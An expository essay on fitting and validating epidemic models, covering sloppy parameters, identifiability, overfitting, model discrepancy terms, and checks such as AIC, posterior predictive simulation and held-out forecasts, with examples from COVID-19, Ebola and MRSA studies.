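The early cases give a far better estimate of the current growth rate, and the separate measurements give a slightly better estimate of the intervention's effect. Combining them estimates that effect much better than using either alone, because the cases fix the stiff direction and the measurements limit the sloppy one. Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that modellers should concentrate on predictions rather than parameters, which is good advice for forecasting but less so for comparing policies.

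These results may not carry over to epidemics. None of the 17 models described an epidemic, though epidemic fits can show the same pattern, as Roosa and Chowell's Zika model did with its tightly determined R0. The difference in data matters more. The growth-factor model could predict interventions partly because Brown's group had fitted it to cells under several different treatments, some with parts of the network disabled. A country in the first month of an epidemic has only one history to fit and has usually tried no measures at all.

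The 48 parameters also make that model look more flexible than it is. Transtrum and colleagues describe a method that removes the least important combination of parameters, refits the model, and repeats. It reduced the model from 29 equations to 6 and from 48 parameters to 12, and the smaller model fitted the same data and made the same predictions. One of the remaining parameters combines seven of the original ones. The number of inputs to a model, such as CovidSim's 940, is therefore a poor guide to how many quantities the data must determine. That number may still be large for other outputs, because the reduction keeps only what matters for the chosen data and predictions.

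### When better parameters made worse predictions

If loosely known parameters make predictions unreliable, more informative experiments should improve the predictions. After Gutenkunst's study, Joshua Apgar and collaborators searched about 164,000 possible experiments on the growth-factor model and found five that together should determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. In *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016), White, Tolman and colleagues tested how such experiments would affect the predictions.

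They simulated the five experiments instead of carrying them out. They wrote a more detailed model with 70 parameters to stand in for the real cell, including chemical steps that the 48-parameter model only approximates. They then fitted the 48-parameter model to the 7,000 simulated data points. With each squared error divided by its expected size, the errors of a good model should have added up to about 7,000. The total was usually above 100,000 and never below 96,000.

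White and colleagues estimate that the new data would determine the parameters to within about 40%, where some had been uncertain by a factor of a million. But the misfit was equivalent to making every measurement error 3.8 times as large. With errors of that size, the model lost its predictive power, because a prediction covers almost the whole range of activity that a protein can have.

Their other test used real data on how many cells in the intestines of mice survive two doses of radiation. A six-parameter model of DNA repair fitted the first 19 experiments reasonably well and reproduced the surprising result that a large dose followed by a small one has a different effect from the reverse order. The researchers then ran new experiments chosen to narrow the parameter estimates. When they fitted the model to all 35 experiments, it was clearly wrong and could no longer reproduce the effect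 of dose order.

White and colleagues attribute this to the details that models leave out. An omitted detail does no harm as long as it hardly affects the data and the predictions. Experiments that make it possible to estimate every parameter are likely to produce data that the omitted details also affect. Model error, the mismatch with the data that remains even at the best parameter values, then becomes larger than the noise. In their two cases, the models predicted better while the parameters were still poorly constrained.

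This challenges the idea that modellers should always try to pin down every parameter, but not the claim that sloppy models can predict. Mark Transtrum, the study's corresponding author, had argued a year earlier, with three of Gutenkunst's co-authors, that trying to infer every microscopic parameter would break such a model. Gutenkunst and colleagues had also conceded that a model can fit and predict well while being wrong in important ways, with one simulated pathway standing in for two real ones. Neither side could offer a way to predict which new conditions will make an omitted detail matter. White's group attributes the difficulty to the lack of a clear boundary between relevant and irrelevant details in sloppy systems. They call for a theory to identify which details matter, and suggest comparing models of different complexity as a start.

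These results also qualify the advice to add a second kind of data. Suppose a model fits a country's deaths but cannot fit deaths, intensive-care patients and a blood survey together. The version fitted to deaths alone may still forecast next week's deaths better. But the failure to fit all three shows that the model should not be trusted to estimate how many people are immune, and it would be a mistake to drop the survey from that estimate just to get the good fit back.

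### Quantities that nobody observes

An epidemic model calculates many quantities that no health authority counts, such as the number of people with immunity. A close fit to the observed series does not guarantee that the model's predictions of these hidden variables are right. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) developed three measures of this problem in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*.

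They start by working out how much the curves change when the parameters p change, separately for the measured variables m and the hidden variables h:

M_ij = ∫ (∂m/∂p_i)·(∂m/∂p_j) dt

H_ij = ∫ (∂h/∂p_i)·(∂h/∂p_j) dt

M is closely related to the Fisher information matrix, but takes no account of noise. The three measures are:

- σ, the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of M. It is the change in the measured curves when the parameters move one unit in the direction that affects those curves least. A high σ means that the data can determine the parameters.
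- η, the change in the hidden curves for that same move. A low η means that the hidden variables stay about the same even where the parameters are least certain.
- μ, the largest possible ratio of change in the hidden curves to change in the measured ones, over all directions. If μ is 30, an error in the measured curves can go with an error 30 times as large in the hidden ones.

Gallo and colleagues applied the measures to a model with four compartments: susceptible people, infectious people with symptoms, infectious people without symptoms, and recovered people. The authorities can count only the infectious people with symptoms and the recovered. By changing the parameter values and the number of unknowns, Gallo and colleagues produced every combination of good and bad results on those measures.

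| Case | Parameters | Hidden variables | σ | η | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | poorly determined | well determined | 0.0096 | 0.012 | 34 |
| B | well determined | well determined | 0.15 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| C | poorly determined | poorly determined | 0.013 | 0.36 | 29 |
| D | well determined | poorly determined | 0.091 | 1.4 | 15 |

Case A supports the defence of sloppy models, because the parameters can change a lot with little effect on either group of curves. In case D, contrary to what most people would expect, the data determine the parameters fairly well, but the small remaining error has a large effect on the number of people infected without symptoms.

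The label on case A is too favourable. Its η is low because η follows only the direction that affects the measured curves least. Its μ is the highest of the four, so in some other direction the hidden variables move 34 times as much as the measured ones. Only case B has a comfortably low μ. The modeller has to estimate nine parameters in A and C but five in B and D, which helps to explain why σ is so much lower in A and C.

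Whether a modeller can reconstruct the hidden epidemic also depends on the share of new infections that cause no symptoms, which the modeller is trying to estimate. With the other parameters held fixed, the data were most informative when that share was 51% and least informative when it was 86%.

Gallo and colleagues then fitted the model to artificial data from case C. They ran a least-squares search from 500 random starting points and kept the 65 results with an error below 2.5%. All of these matched the measured curves, but on average they greatly overestimated the number of people infected without symptoms. An MCMC fit to the same data, with priors that favoured no values over others, also matched the measured curves but greatly underestimated that number.

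Their last test used a realistic nine-compartment model of covid-19 in Italy. Official data covered four compartments: people isolating at home, hospital patients, detected recoveries and deaths. The other five were susceptible people, exposed people, undetected cases with and without symptoms, and undetected recoveries. The fit covered 24 February to 6 July 2020 and let transmission and detection rates change when the government changed its restrictions or testing policy. Of 500 searches, 40 ended with an error below 1.4%. These 40 fits were almost indistinguishable on the four compartments with official data but very different on the other five. Gallo and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty about infections without symptoms makes it questionable to base policy on the model.

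The spread among the 40 fits depends on where the searches started and on where the researchers drew the line for a good fit, so it is not a confidence interval. Clinical studies could have supplied some parameters, such as recovery and death rates, but the researchers left them all free, which widened the spread. All 40 fits agree on the recent course of hospital patient numbers, so the test does not show that the model would forecast those numbers badly for the next week or two. The fits' disagreement about undetected recoveries matters for longer forecasts, because the number of those recoveries determines how many people a second wave can still infect.

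### Forecasting with every plausible parameter set

If many parameter sets fit the data, a forecaster can run the model with all of them. Mena, Velasco-Hernandez and colleagues (2020) did this for Mexico City in *Using posterior predictive distributions to analyse epidemic models*, using a sample from the posterior. They argued that epidemic models are sloppy, so a forecast from the single best fit is unsafe.

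Their model adds hospital patients, critically ill patients and deaths to the SEIR model. They fitted it to new cases, hospital admissions and critical cases from 27 February to 29 April 2020. The city introduced distancing measures on 23 March, which the model represented as a single lasting cut in transmission. In the fit, the reproduction number fell only from 2.48 to 2.03 (18%), so infections were still growing.

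Across all the runs, new infections peaked on 18 May on average, with a standard deviation of 17 days. Mena and colleagues thought the peak would most likely come in late May or early June, and the average is presumably earlier because some runs peaked much sooner. The government planned to lift restrictions on 30 May. The researchers warned that this might coincide with the peak, and recommended reconsidering the date and reopening gradually.

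They defend the standard deviation of 17 days as small compared with a first wave of about nine months. But it is large for a decision about one date at the end of May, since one standard deviation either side of the average runs from 1 May to 4 June. The range was still useful because it showed officials that they could not count on the peak being over. The best-fitting curve alone would have given one date without showing this risk. The 17 days include only the uncertainty about this one model's parameters, and a change in people's behaviour after April would have added to the uncertainty.

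A range of this kind can also be narrow only because of the modeller's prior assumptions. In the city, if the modeller assumed a standard deviation of 0.01 in the sloppy direction instead of 0.1, the uncertainty about growth after the 40% cut would fall from 0.029 to 0.005 with no new data. In *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations*, Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues (2022) propose detecting this by calculating the stiff directions twice, once from the posterior and once with the influence of the prior removed.

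Their simplest example is a standard formula for the speed of a chemical reaction, with three parameters. The data in the example contain information only about the product of two of them. When they gave the third parameter a narrow prior centred on a wrong value, it appeared in the posterior to be the best-determined quantity in the model. The second calculation correctly identified the product as the best-determined quantity. Epidemic modellers who take an infectious period from the literature could use the same comparison to check whether a confident projection depends on their data or on the value they chose.

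### Good forecasts and wrong causes

If a model's output barely changes when most of its parameters change, its forecasts can be good even when those parameters are poorly known. For the same reason, a successful forecast is weak evidence for the parameter values and the mechanisms they describe. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, make this argument about detailed simulations of living cells. The model may be a trustworthy forecasting tool without explaining why the system behaves as it does.

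Gelens and colleagues illustrate this with the cycle of cell division in frog eggs. A detailed model with 13 free parameters and a reduced one with three produce nearly the same oscillations. In the detailed model, changes in the internal reaction rates can compensate for changes in how fast the cell makes and destroys a key protein, so a wide range of rates fits the observed rhythm. The reduced model replaces the internal reactions with a response that researchers have measured directly, and a much narrower range fits. They recommend building both simpler and more detailed models to find out which parts a result depends on. They do not claim that the parameters of simple models are always easier to determine, since further measurements could also narrow the range in the detailed model.

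If the forecast of next week's cases in the city is accurate, it supports R0 = 3, R0 = 2 and R0 = 1.5 equally. A curve that grows at a rate of 0.2 per day and doesn't represent infectious people would have forecast the cases just as well. *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology* (2026) makes the general point that good prediction does not require a mechanistic model and may rest on associations that persist beyond the data. Accurate short-term forecasts are therefore a poor reason to trust the same model's prediction of the effect of closing schools.

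The case for many-parameter models is strongest for short forecasts under unchanged conditions. Such a forecast extends the same series the model was fitted to, so it depends on the same stiff combinations of parameters. Parameter errors that cancelled over the past few weeks will keep cancelling as long as behaviour, testing and immunity stay roughly the same.

A new intervention usually changes the balance between β and γ, so the errors no longer cancel. The size of its effect is also a new parameter, and the past data contain no information about it. If the city's modeller expects a measure to cut transmission by 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the uncertainty about the growth rate rises from 0.029 to 0.049. The 95% range then runs from infections halving every 12 days to doubling every 5 days.

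Once the measure has been in force for a few weeks, the data reflect the new growth rate and short-term forecasts become dependable again. Suppose growth falls from 0.20 to 0.04 per day. If the modeller has independent evidence that the measure cut transmission by 40%, they can infer that β was 0.4. Without that evidence, a 53% cut with β at 0.3 or a 27% cut with β at 0.6 explains the fall equally well.

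These three explanations give the same forecast if the measure stays, or if the city lifts it and people return to their old habits. Their forecasts differ if the city adds a second measure that cuts the remaining transmission by a fifth. Infections would then keep growing slowly if β was 0.3, decline slowly if it was 0.4, and halve every two weeks if it was 0.6.

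## How a wrong model can be made to fit

The competing explanations for the city all used the same equations and differed only in their parameter values. A model can also fit past cases closely when its equations are wrong, or when it is flexible enough to fit the random noise in the counts. Both problems lead to bad forecasts. A model that fits noise needs less flexibility, but one that leaves out something important may need more.

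### Matching the noise

In 1953 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked Freeman Dyson how many adjustable parameters he had used to make his calculations agree with Fermi's measurements. Dyson said four. By Dyson's account, Fermi replied that the mathematician John von Neumann used to say "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that with five he could make it wiggle its trunk. If a model is flexible enough to fit almost any data, a good fit is only weak evidence that the model is right.

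Overfitting means matching random variation in past data, which improves the fit but makes predictions of new data worse. Suppose the city's modeller has 15 daily case counts, each with a random error of about 10%, and wants to forecast the level of cases a week after the last count. The modeller fits a curve to the logarithm of the counts. The curve's growth rate can be constant (two parameters), change steadily (three) or change at a varying rate (four).

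Each extra parameter brings the curve closer to the 15 counts, whatever the epidemic is really doing, but the forecast can get much worse. The table gives the typical factor by which the forecast misses for one epidemic that grows steadily and two that slow down.

| Fitted growth rate | Parameters | Steady growth | Growth rate falls by 0.002 a day | Growth rate falls by 0.01 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
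| Constant | 2 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 2.4 |
| Changes steadily | 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Changes along a bend | 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Statisticians split the expected error of a forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the average error the forecasts would have if the modeller could collect the data many times. Variance is the scatter of those forecasts around their average, caused by the different random errors in each set of data. Noise is the random error in the future count itself, which no model can predict and which the table leaves out.

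The four-parameter curve has no bias in any of the three epidemics, but its variance is enormous because it bends to follow the errors in the counts, and extrapolating a week ahead magnifies the bends. When growth slows by 0.002 a day, the two-parameter curve forecasts better than the three-parameter curve, even though only the three-parameter curve has the correct form. The two-parameter curve's small bias adds less error than estimating a third parameter from 15 noisy counts. When growth slows by 0.01 a day, that bias becomes the main source of error, and the two-parameter curve's forecast is far too high.

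Von Neumann's remark suggests counting parameters, but the count can be a poor guide to how closely a model can fit noise. The formula y = sin(ax) has one parameter, and with a suitable value of a the curve passes as close as one likes to almost any set of points with y-values between −1 and 1. CovidSim has 940 inputs, but if a modeller fixes 939 of them and fits only the last, the model has very little freedom to fit noise. The fixed values can still be wrong, which adds bias instead of variance.

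Priors have a similar effect. Suppose the city's modeller uses the three-parameter curve with a prior that the growth rate changes by about 0.002 a day in either direction. The curve then has 2.3 effective parameters by the usual measure, instead of 3. If the prior is sound, the typical miss falls to a factor of 1.19, which is better than with the free three-parameter curve or the constant one. But if growth is really slowing by 0.01 a day, the forecast misses by a factor of about 1.9, because the prior keeps the curve too straight.

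These effective counts hold only if the modeller chose the fixed values and priors without looking at the data. If the modeller adjusts an input by hand until the curve looks right and then reports it as an assumption, the count omits a fitted parameter.

### Standing in for a missing mechanism

Model error is harder to notice than overfitting because the fitted parameters can compensate for it. If the equations leave out something that affects the epidemic, the fitting procedure moves the free parameters to false values that reproduce its effect on the curve.

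The epidemic in the earlier example has an R0 of 2.5, a latent period of three days, an infectious period of five days and a growth rate of about 0.15 per day. A modeller who fits the SIR model, which has no latent period, and correctly fixes the infectious period at five days will estimate an R0 of about 1.7. The fit to the early cases is as good as it could be, but the estimate implies that a 42% cut in transmission would stop the growth, when the cut required is 60%. More days of data from the early growth phase would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.7.

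*A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) shows this with growth curves. When the fitted curve used the wrong form for how crowding slows growth, a large data set gave a very tight posterior around biased parameter values, and the bias depended on the starting conditions. In effect, choosing a form for such a term is as strong an assumption as fixing a parameter, but tables of parameters seldom list it.

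A wrong model structure affects some outputs more than others. *A Likelihood Approach for Real-Time Calibration of Stochastic Compartmental Epidemic Models* reports a test in which the simulated epidemic had a latent stage and the fitted model did not. Every calibration method kept its performance on most measures, but none could estimate the current reproduction number after the peak.

Adding random variation to a wrong model can reduce the bias in its parameter estimates. *Robust Parameter Estimation in Dynamical Systems by Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) fitted two SIR models, one with random variation in transmission and removal and one without, to 1,000 simulated SEIR epidemics. The model with random variation always gave the less biased R0, but its estimates had a larger variance in cases where the simpler model was right.

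Changing behaviour is the mechanism that epidemic models most often lack. Suppose that 36,000 of the city's million people have caught the disease, that β started at 0.4 and γ is 0.2, and that people have gradually become more careful, so the growth rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 per day. In an SIR model with a constant β, growth can slow only as fewer people remain susceptible. With these rates, growth falls to 0.1 per day when 25% of the city has been infected. If the share of infections that the authorities record is a free parameter, the model can still fit the recorded cases, but with that share far too low and total infections at 250,000.

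This fit predicts that the number of infectious people will peak in about a week, when half the city has caught the disease. In reality the peak is more than three weeks away if people stay careful. If they relax, infections will again grow at almost 0.19 per day. Errors of this kind are part of a dispute about a model of the English epidemic and about how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented.

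Cazelles, Champagne and Dureau (2018), in *Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying parameters in stochastic models*, measured how little a wrong assumption about transmission can affect the fit. They simulated a disease whose transmission rate rises and falls in a yearly cycle and a three-year cycle. They then fitted three models to the simulated cases. One had both cycles, one had only the yearly cycle, and one assumed no cycle but let the transmission rate drift at random. The errors are root mean square, and the last column is the average width of the range containing the middle half of the posterior.

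| Fitted transmission rate | Parameters | Error in cases | Error in transmission rate | Width of range for transmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cycles (correct) | 8 | 4.80 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Yearly cycle only | 7 | 5.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Free to drift | 5 | 4.83 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The model with only the yearly cycle fits the cases nearly as well as the correct one. Its error in the transmission rate is five times as large, but its posterior is just as narrow, so neither the fit nor the stated uncertainty reveals the error. Letting the rate drift gives a much better estimate with a much wider range, and the gain in accuracy is worth the added uncertainty.

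The drifting model also has the fewest parameters of the three, although it is the most flexible. One parameter sets how fast the transmission rate can drift, and the rate can then follow almost any path. This flexibility helps the model reconstruct past transmission, but its forecast is only that the rate will stay roughly where it was, with uncertainty that widens every day.

### Intervals that are too narrow

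A fit also goes wrong if the observation model is wrong. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) studied two practices common during the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic: fitting cumulative cases instead of weekly new cases, and using deterministic models, which leave out chance.

King and colleagues used a model that included chance to simulate 500 outbreaks, each 39 weeks long, at each of three levels of reporting noise. They then fitted a deterministic version of the model to the weekly counts and to the cumulative counts. Both gave R0 estimates that were about right on average, though individual estimates could be far off. But the intervals from cumulative counts, which should have contained the true R0 99% of the time, contained it only about 25% of the time.

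The cause is again the assumption of independent errors, which cumulative counts badly violate. If hospitals happen to report 30 cases too many in the third week, only that week's number is wrong in the weekly series, but in the cumulative series every later total is also 30 too high. Cumulative curves also look smooth, so the fit underestimates the noise in the reports. The close match between curve and data comes partly from adding up the counts, though readers are likely to find it reassuring.

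Leaving chance out of the model narrows the forecast further, because the only uncertainty left comes from the parameter estimates and the reporting errors. In forecasts of Ebola in Sierra Leone, a deterministic model fitted to cumulative cases gave a narrow band, while a model that included chance and was fitted to weekly cases gave a much broader one that kept widening.

King and colleagues recommend that modellers never fit cumulative counts, avoid forecasting with deterministic models, prefer models that include chance in most circumstances, and check the effects of any assumption they have to violate. There is no good reason to fit cumulative counts, since the weekly counts contain the same information. Avoiding deterministic forecasts matters most in small outbreaks. In a large national epidemic, errors in the equations or in the assumed behaviour are likely to matter more than chance.

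Even with weekly counts, a model that assumes too little scatter gives intervals that are too narrow. *Anchoring the mean generation time in the SEIR to mitigate biases* fitted models that assumed Poisson scatter to data with more scatter than that, and the intervals for R0 were narrow and missed the true value.

### A term for the model's own error

If the equations are wrong, a modeller can try to say so inside the statistical model. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the standard way to do it. Vaidyanathan (2014), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, a set of slides on their paper, gives the equation, which in one line is

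z_i = ρ·η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + e_i

Here z_i is an observation made under conditions x_i, such as the date and the measures in force during an epidemic. The function η(x_i, θ) is the simulation's output with parameters θ, ρ is an unknown multiplier, and e_i is the random error of the observation. The new term is the discrepancy δ(x_i), the difference between reality and the simulation. Nobody knows its shape, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby conditions have similar errors. The V_model of history matching is a cruder version that specifies how large the error may be but not its shape.

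Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested the idea on an example simple enough to see through. A machine turns effort x into work. Its efficiency θ is 0.65, so a model without friction predicts that the work done is θx. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

true work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives the results of fitting the frictionless model, with no discrepancy term, to simulated measurements. Each entry is the estimate of θ, with its standard deviation in brackets.

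| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

Taking more measurements makes the estimate more certain but does not correct it. With 91 measurements at high effort, the true value of 0.65 lies 17 standard deviations from the estimate. The best-fitting value also depends on the range of effort, because θ compensates for a different amount of friction in each range.

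Correcting the efficiency without adding friction to the model would make some predictions worse. At an effort of 6, the machine does 3.0 units of work. The frictionless model predicts 3.9 with the true efficiency and 3.4 with the biased value estimated from efforts up to 4. A false value that compensates for a missing mechanism can therefore be useful in a forecast, but it is still wrong as a measurement of efficiency.

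Adding the discrepancy term with a general-purpose Gaussian process made the posterior for θ much wider. It no longer tightened around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions for an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the measurements, were accurate and improved with more data. At an effort of 6, outside the range, more data did not help. This is because, for any value of θ, some curve δ(x) makes the sum of the simulation and δ(x) match reality exactly. The measurements can determine that sum, but only the prior can divide it between the simulation and its error.

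The analysis recovered the machine's true efficiency when the error term included realistic information about friction. The error had to be zero, with zero slope, at zero effort, and had to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) confirms that this version performs well on the simple machine, but adds that such conditions are hard to obtain in practice.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term whenever the differences between the data and the fitted model form a smooth pattern, to prevent biased parameter estimates. The simple machine shows that the term cannot be relied on to prevent bias unless the modeller knows something about the model's error. The term does reliably widen the intervals, which is still useful.

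An epidemic model that ignores changes in people's behaviour should be about right on the first day, before anyone reacts, and should overstate transmission more and more as deaths mount. But this error is harder to predict than one from ignoring friction, because friction follows the same law every day, while people's caution changes with the news. A first lockdown is a new situation, and *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models*, a review of heart-cell modelling, notes that there is no obvious way to forecast the discrepancy between model and reality in one.

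A newer proposal changes the posterior but not the simulator. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) includes an SIR example in which the simulator is wrong. The ordinary Bayesian posterior concentrates on a few parameter values, and its predictions can be grossly overconfident. The predictively oriented posterior keeps a spread of values in proportion to the mismatch with the data. Its predictions are still mixtures of SIR curves, so their spread can reflect the simulator's error, but they do not supply the missing mechanism.

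### What each check can catch

Information criteria are a check on overfitting that needs no extra data. The best known is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2p

Here L is the highest likelihood the model reaches and p is the number of fitted parameters. Modellers prefer the model with the lower score, and an extra parameter lowers the score only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it. When the number of observations n is small, they add 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the score and call the result AICc.

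Weston Roda and collaborators, in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?* (2020), applied the criterion to confirmed cases from Wuhan after its lockdown on 23 January 2020. They found that an SIR model did much better than an SEIR model and concluded that more complex models may not predict more reliably. In *Mathematical Modeling of the COVID-19 Epidemics* (2023), a thesis from the same research group, Han reports an AICc of 174 for SIR and 186 for SEIR on cases from 21 January to 4 February. Modellers normally treat a gap that large as decisive.

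The gap between the scores comes entirely from the penalty for fitted quantities. With 14 observations, the penalty is about 12 for the SIR model, which has four fitted quantities, and 24 for the SEIR model, which has six. Without it, both models score 162, so they fitted the cases equally well. The simpler model was the right choice for describing two weeks of counts, but its lower score is no evidence against a latent period, which covid-19 does have. A modeller who took the SIR model's R0 as a fact about the virus would risk estimating 1.7 when the true value is 2.5.

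Choosing the better-scoring model did not settle the forecast either. Han shows two fits of the SIR model with identical likelihoods. In one, infectious people were diagnosed after about a day (a rate of 0.909 per day), and in the other after about ten days (0.102 per day). Both fits match the reported cases but then lead to very different peaks. Roda and his collaborators think this ambiguity is the main reason published forecasts for Wuhan disagreed so widely. According to Han, the predicted peaks ranged from mid-February to late March, and the predicted totals from 50,000 infections to millions.

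An information criterion can also reveal a missing mechanism if one of the candidate models contains it. *A Multi-Region SEIR Model Incorporating Inter-County Mobility and Time-Dependent Transmission Dynamics* reports fits to covid-19 cases in North Carolina from June to November 2021. For the statewide SEIR model, the AIC fell from 2,490 with constant transmission to 1,920 when transmission could vary linearly over time and 1,750 when it could vary quadratically. Transmission evidently changed. But the AIC only ranks the candidates, and the best of them may still be a bad model. A quadratic curve extended for a few months gives absurdly high or negative transmission.

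Posterior predictive simulation tests a model on its own. The steps are:

1. Draw a parameter set from the posterior and simulate a data set with it, including the noise.
2. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Calculate some feature of each simulated data set, such as the height of the peak or the week-to-week variation.
4. See where the same feature of the real data falls among the simulated ones.

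If a feature of the real data lies far outside the range that a model simulates, the model is wrong in a way that affects that feature. King and colleagues ran a version of this check on their best-fitting Ebola models. The simulated outbreaks followed the overall trend of the real ones but varied more from week to week. The team measured this by correlating each week's cases with the previous week's, in the data and in 500 simulations. For Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole, the real correlation was at the extreme upper end of the simulated range. The Sierra Leone model passed this test but looked less convincing under stricter ones.

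The team thinks Ebola was probably moving between local hotspots, while the model assumed that everyone in a country could infect everyone else. If so, restricting movement and coordinating control between districts might help, but the model could not represent either measure.

A posterior predictive check will nearly always pass if it tests a feature that the fit has already matched. Han's later model of covid-19 in Alberta had a posterior predictive p-value of 0.54, where values near 0 or 1 would signal a problem, and Han takes this as a sign of a good fit. But the feature tested was the total squared error divided by the noise variance, and the noise variance was a fitted parameter. If the curve had been worse, the estimated noise would have been larger and the p-value would still have been near one half.

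One Monte Carlo test of a fitting procedure is to simulate data from a model with known parameters, refit the model to those data, and check whether the fit recovers the parameters. In *System identifiability in a time-evolving agent-based model*, Robin, Cascante-Vega and colleagues (2024) applied this test to an individual-based model of MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, in four New York hospitals. They had the admission records of 278,522 patients and 1,845 positive cultures over almost four years. They took two parameters from earlier studies and fitted two others, the rate at which patients in the same ward pass on the bacterium and the chance that a new patient already carries it.

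Three separate runs of the fit all gave a transmission rate of 0.015 per day and a carriage rate of 4.3% on admission. Simulations with these values mostly bracketed the observed cultures. By the usual standards, the fit was a success. But when the team simulated three new data sets with exactly those values and fitted the model to each, the estimates differed from one data set to the next.

A map of the likelihood showed that the good fits lie along a line on which a lower carriage rate offsets a higher transmission rate. The share of cases caught in hospital ranges from almost none at one end of the line to nearly 30% at the other, and the total number of carriers differs by 80% between the ends. The simulated benefit of a measure that cut transmission on the wards by 70% depended heavily on which point of the line the researchers used. Separating the cultures taken in a patient's first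 two days from later ones shortened the line in one example, because early positives come almost entirely from outside the hospital, but the improvement varied a great deal between simulated data sets.

The team generated the test data with the model's own equations, so the test detected weak identifiability but could not have detected model error. A modeller can look for model error by simulating with one model and fitting another, as in the tests that fitted SIR models to SEIR epidemics. Such a test covers only the errors the modeller thinks of.

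The most direct way to test a forecast is to hold out part of the data, fit the model to the rest and score its predictions of the held-out part. In a time series, the held-out part should be the end. If the modeller leaves out scattered days instead, the model only has to fill gaps between known values, which is easier than forecasting. In the example with 15 counts, a week of held-out data would quickly show how badly the four-parameter curve forecasts.

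The held-out data must also contain enough events to show an error. *Bayesian validation framework for dynamic epidemic models* describes a community-by-community check of a simulated HIV epidemic. One community had so little infection throughout that its data could not show whether the model was valid.

Other kinds of data can test quantities that the fitted series does not show. Han's Alberta model implied that 0.72% of the population (interval 0.48% to 1.01%) had been infected by the end of the first wave. An antibody survey in June 2020 found 0.92% (interval 0.72% to 1.13%). This agreement is much better evidence for the model than its p-value, but the test was not blind, because Han finished the thesis three years after the survey.

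A forecast that misses by 20% may be excellent or poor, depending on how far a simpler model, such as one that assumes a constant growth rate, would have missed. If a detailed simulation cannot beat the simpler model on weeks not used for fitting, its detail is not improving the forecast. The detail may still be needed to answer questions that the simpler model cannot, such as what happens if schools close, but then the modeller needs other evidence that the detail is right.

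### Held-out data and policy changes

None of these tests, as modellers usually run them, shows whether a forecast will stay accurate after a policy change. If the city's modeller fits the first 20 days of cases and tests the fit on the next seven, the three possible epidemics all get the same excellent score, although they diverge after a 40% cut in transmission. They score the same because the held-out week comes from the same phase of the epidemic as the fitted data, with the same behaviour and growth rate.

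An SIR model in which immunity explains a slowdown that was really caused by caution would still predict a few held-out days well if people stayed equally careful. It would fail when they relaxed, because it doesn't include changes in behavior. A held-out test therefore supports forecasts only for conditions like those in the held-out data.

*A simple transmission dynamics model for predicting the evolution of COVID-19* compares earlier forecasts of confirmed cases in Wuhan for the end of February 2020, after weeks of strict control. An SEIR model with constant parameters forecast 11,044 cases with an R0 of 1.9, 70,258 with an R0 of 2.6 and 227,989 with an R0 of 3.1. These forecasts were 78% too low, 43% too high and 364% too high, respectively. Some of this error comes from not knowing R0, but a model with constant transmission could not have reproduced the levelling-off of cases with any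 of the three values.

A proper test must include a change of policy that was not in the data used to fit the model. The modeller fits the model to data up to the day before a measure begins, adds the measure with the strength assumed at the time, and compares the forecast with what followed. Someone who knows the outcome can easily pick the right strength without meaning to, so the test is most convincing when the forecast was published in advance. The modeller can also fit the model to one region and predict the effect of the same measure in another, assuming that people in both respond alike.

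Tests that predict the effect of a policy change left out of the fitting are scarce, because an epidemic usually has hundreds of daily counts but only a handful of policy changes, often several at once. In March 2020, most European countries had no earlier lockdown of their own to use for such a test.

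## Which parameters matter: sensitivity analysis and the tests of CovidSim

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's output. It can be done even when no policy change is available to test the model, because it needs only the model and a plausible range for each input. For the same reason, it can't show whether the model is right. Its main use, as *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis in Epidemic Modelling using Polynomial Chaos* (2021) explains, is to find the inputs that, if known more precisely, would most reduce the uncertainty in the output.

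### One-at-a-time variation

The simplest method is to move one input across its range while all the others stay at their usual values. *Elementary Effects Analysis of factors controlling COVID-19 infections in computational simulation* (2020) applied it to four inputs that describe control measures and scored each one by

sensitivity = (Y_max − Y_min) / Y_max

Here Y is the median peak number of infections, so a score of 0.6 means the lowest peak was 60% below the highest. The inputs that describe the virus stayed fixed, so the ranking of the measures holds for only one version of the virus.

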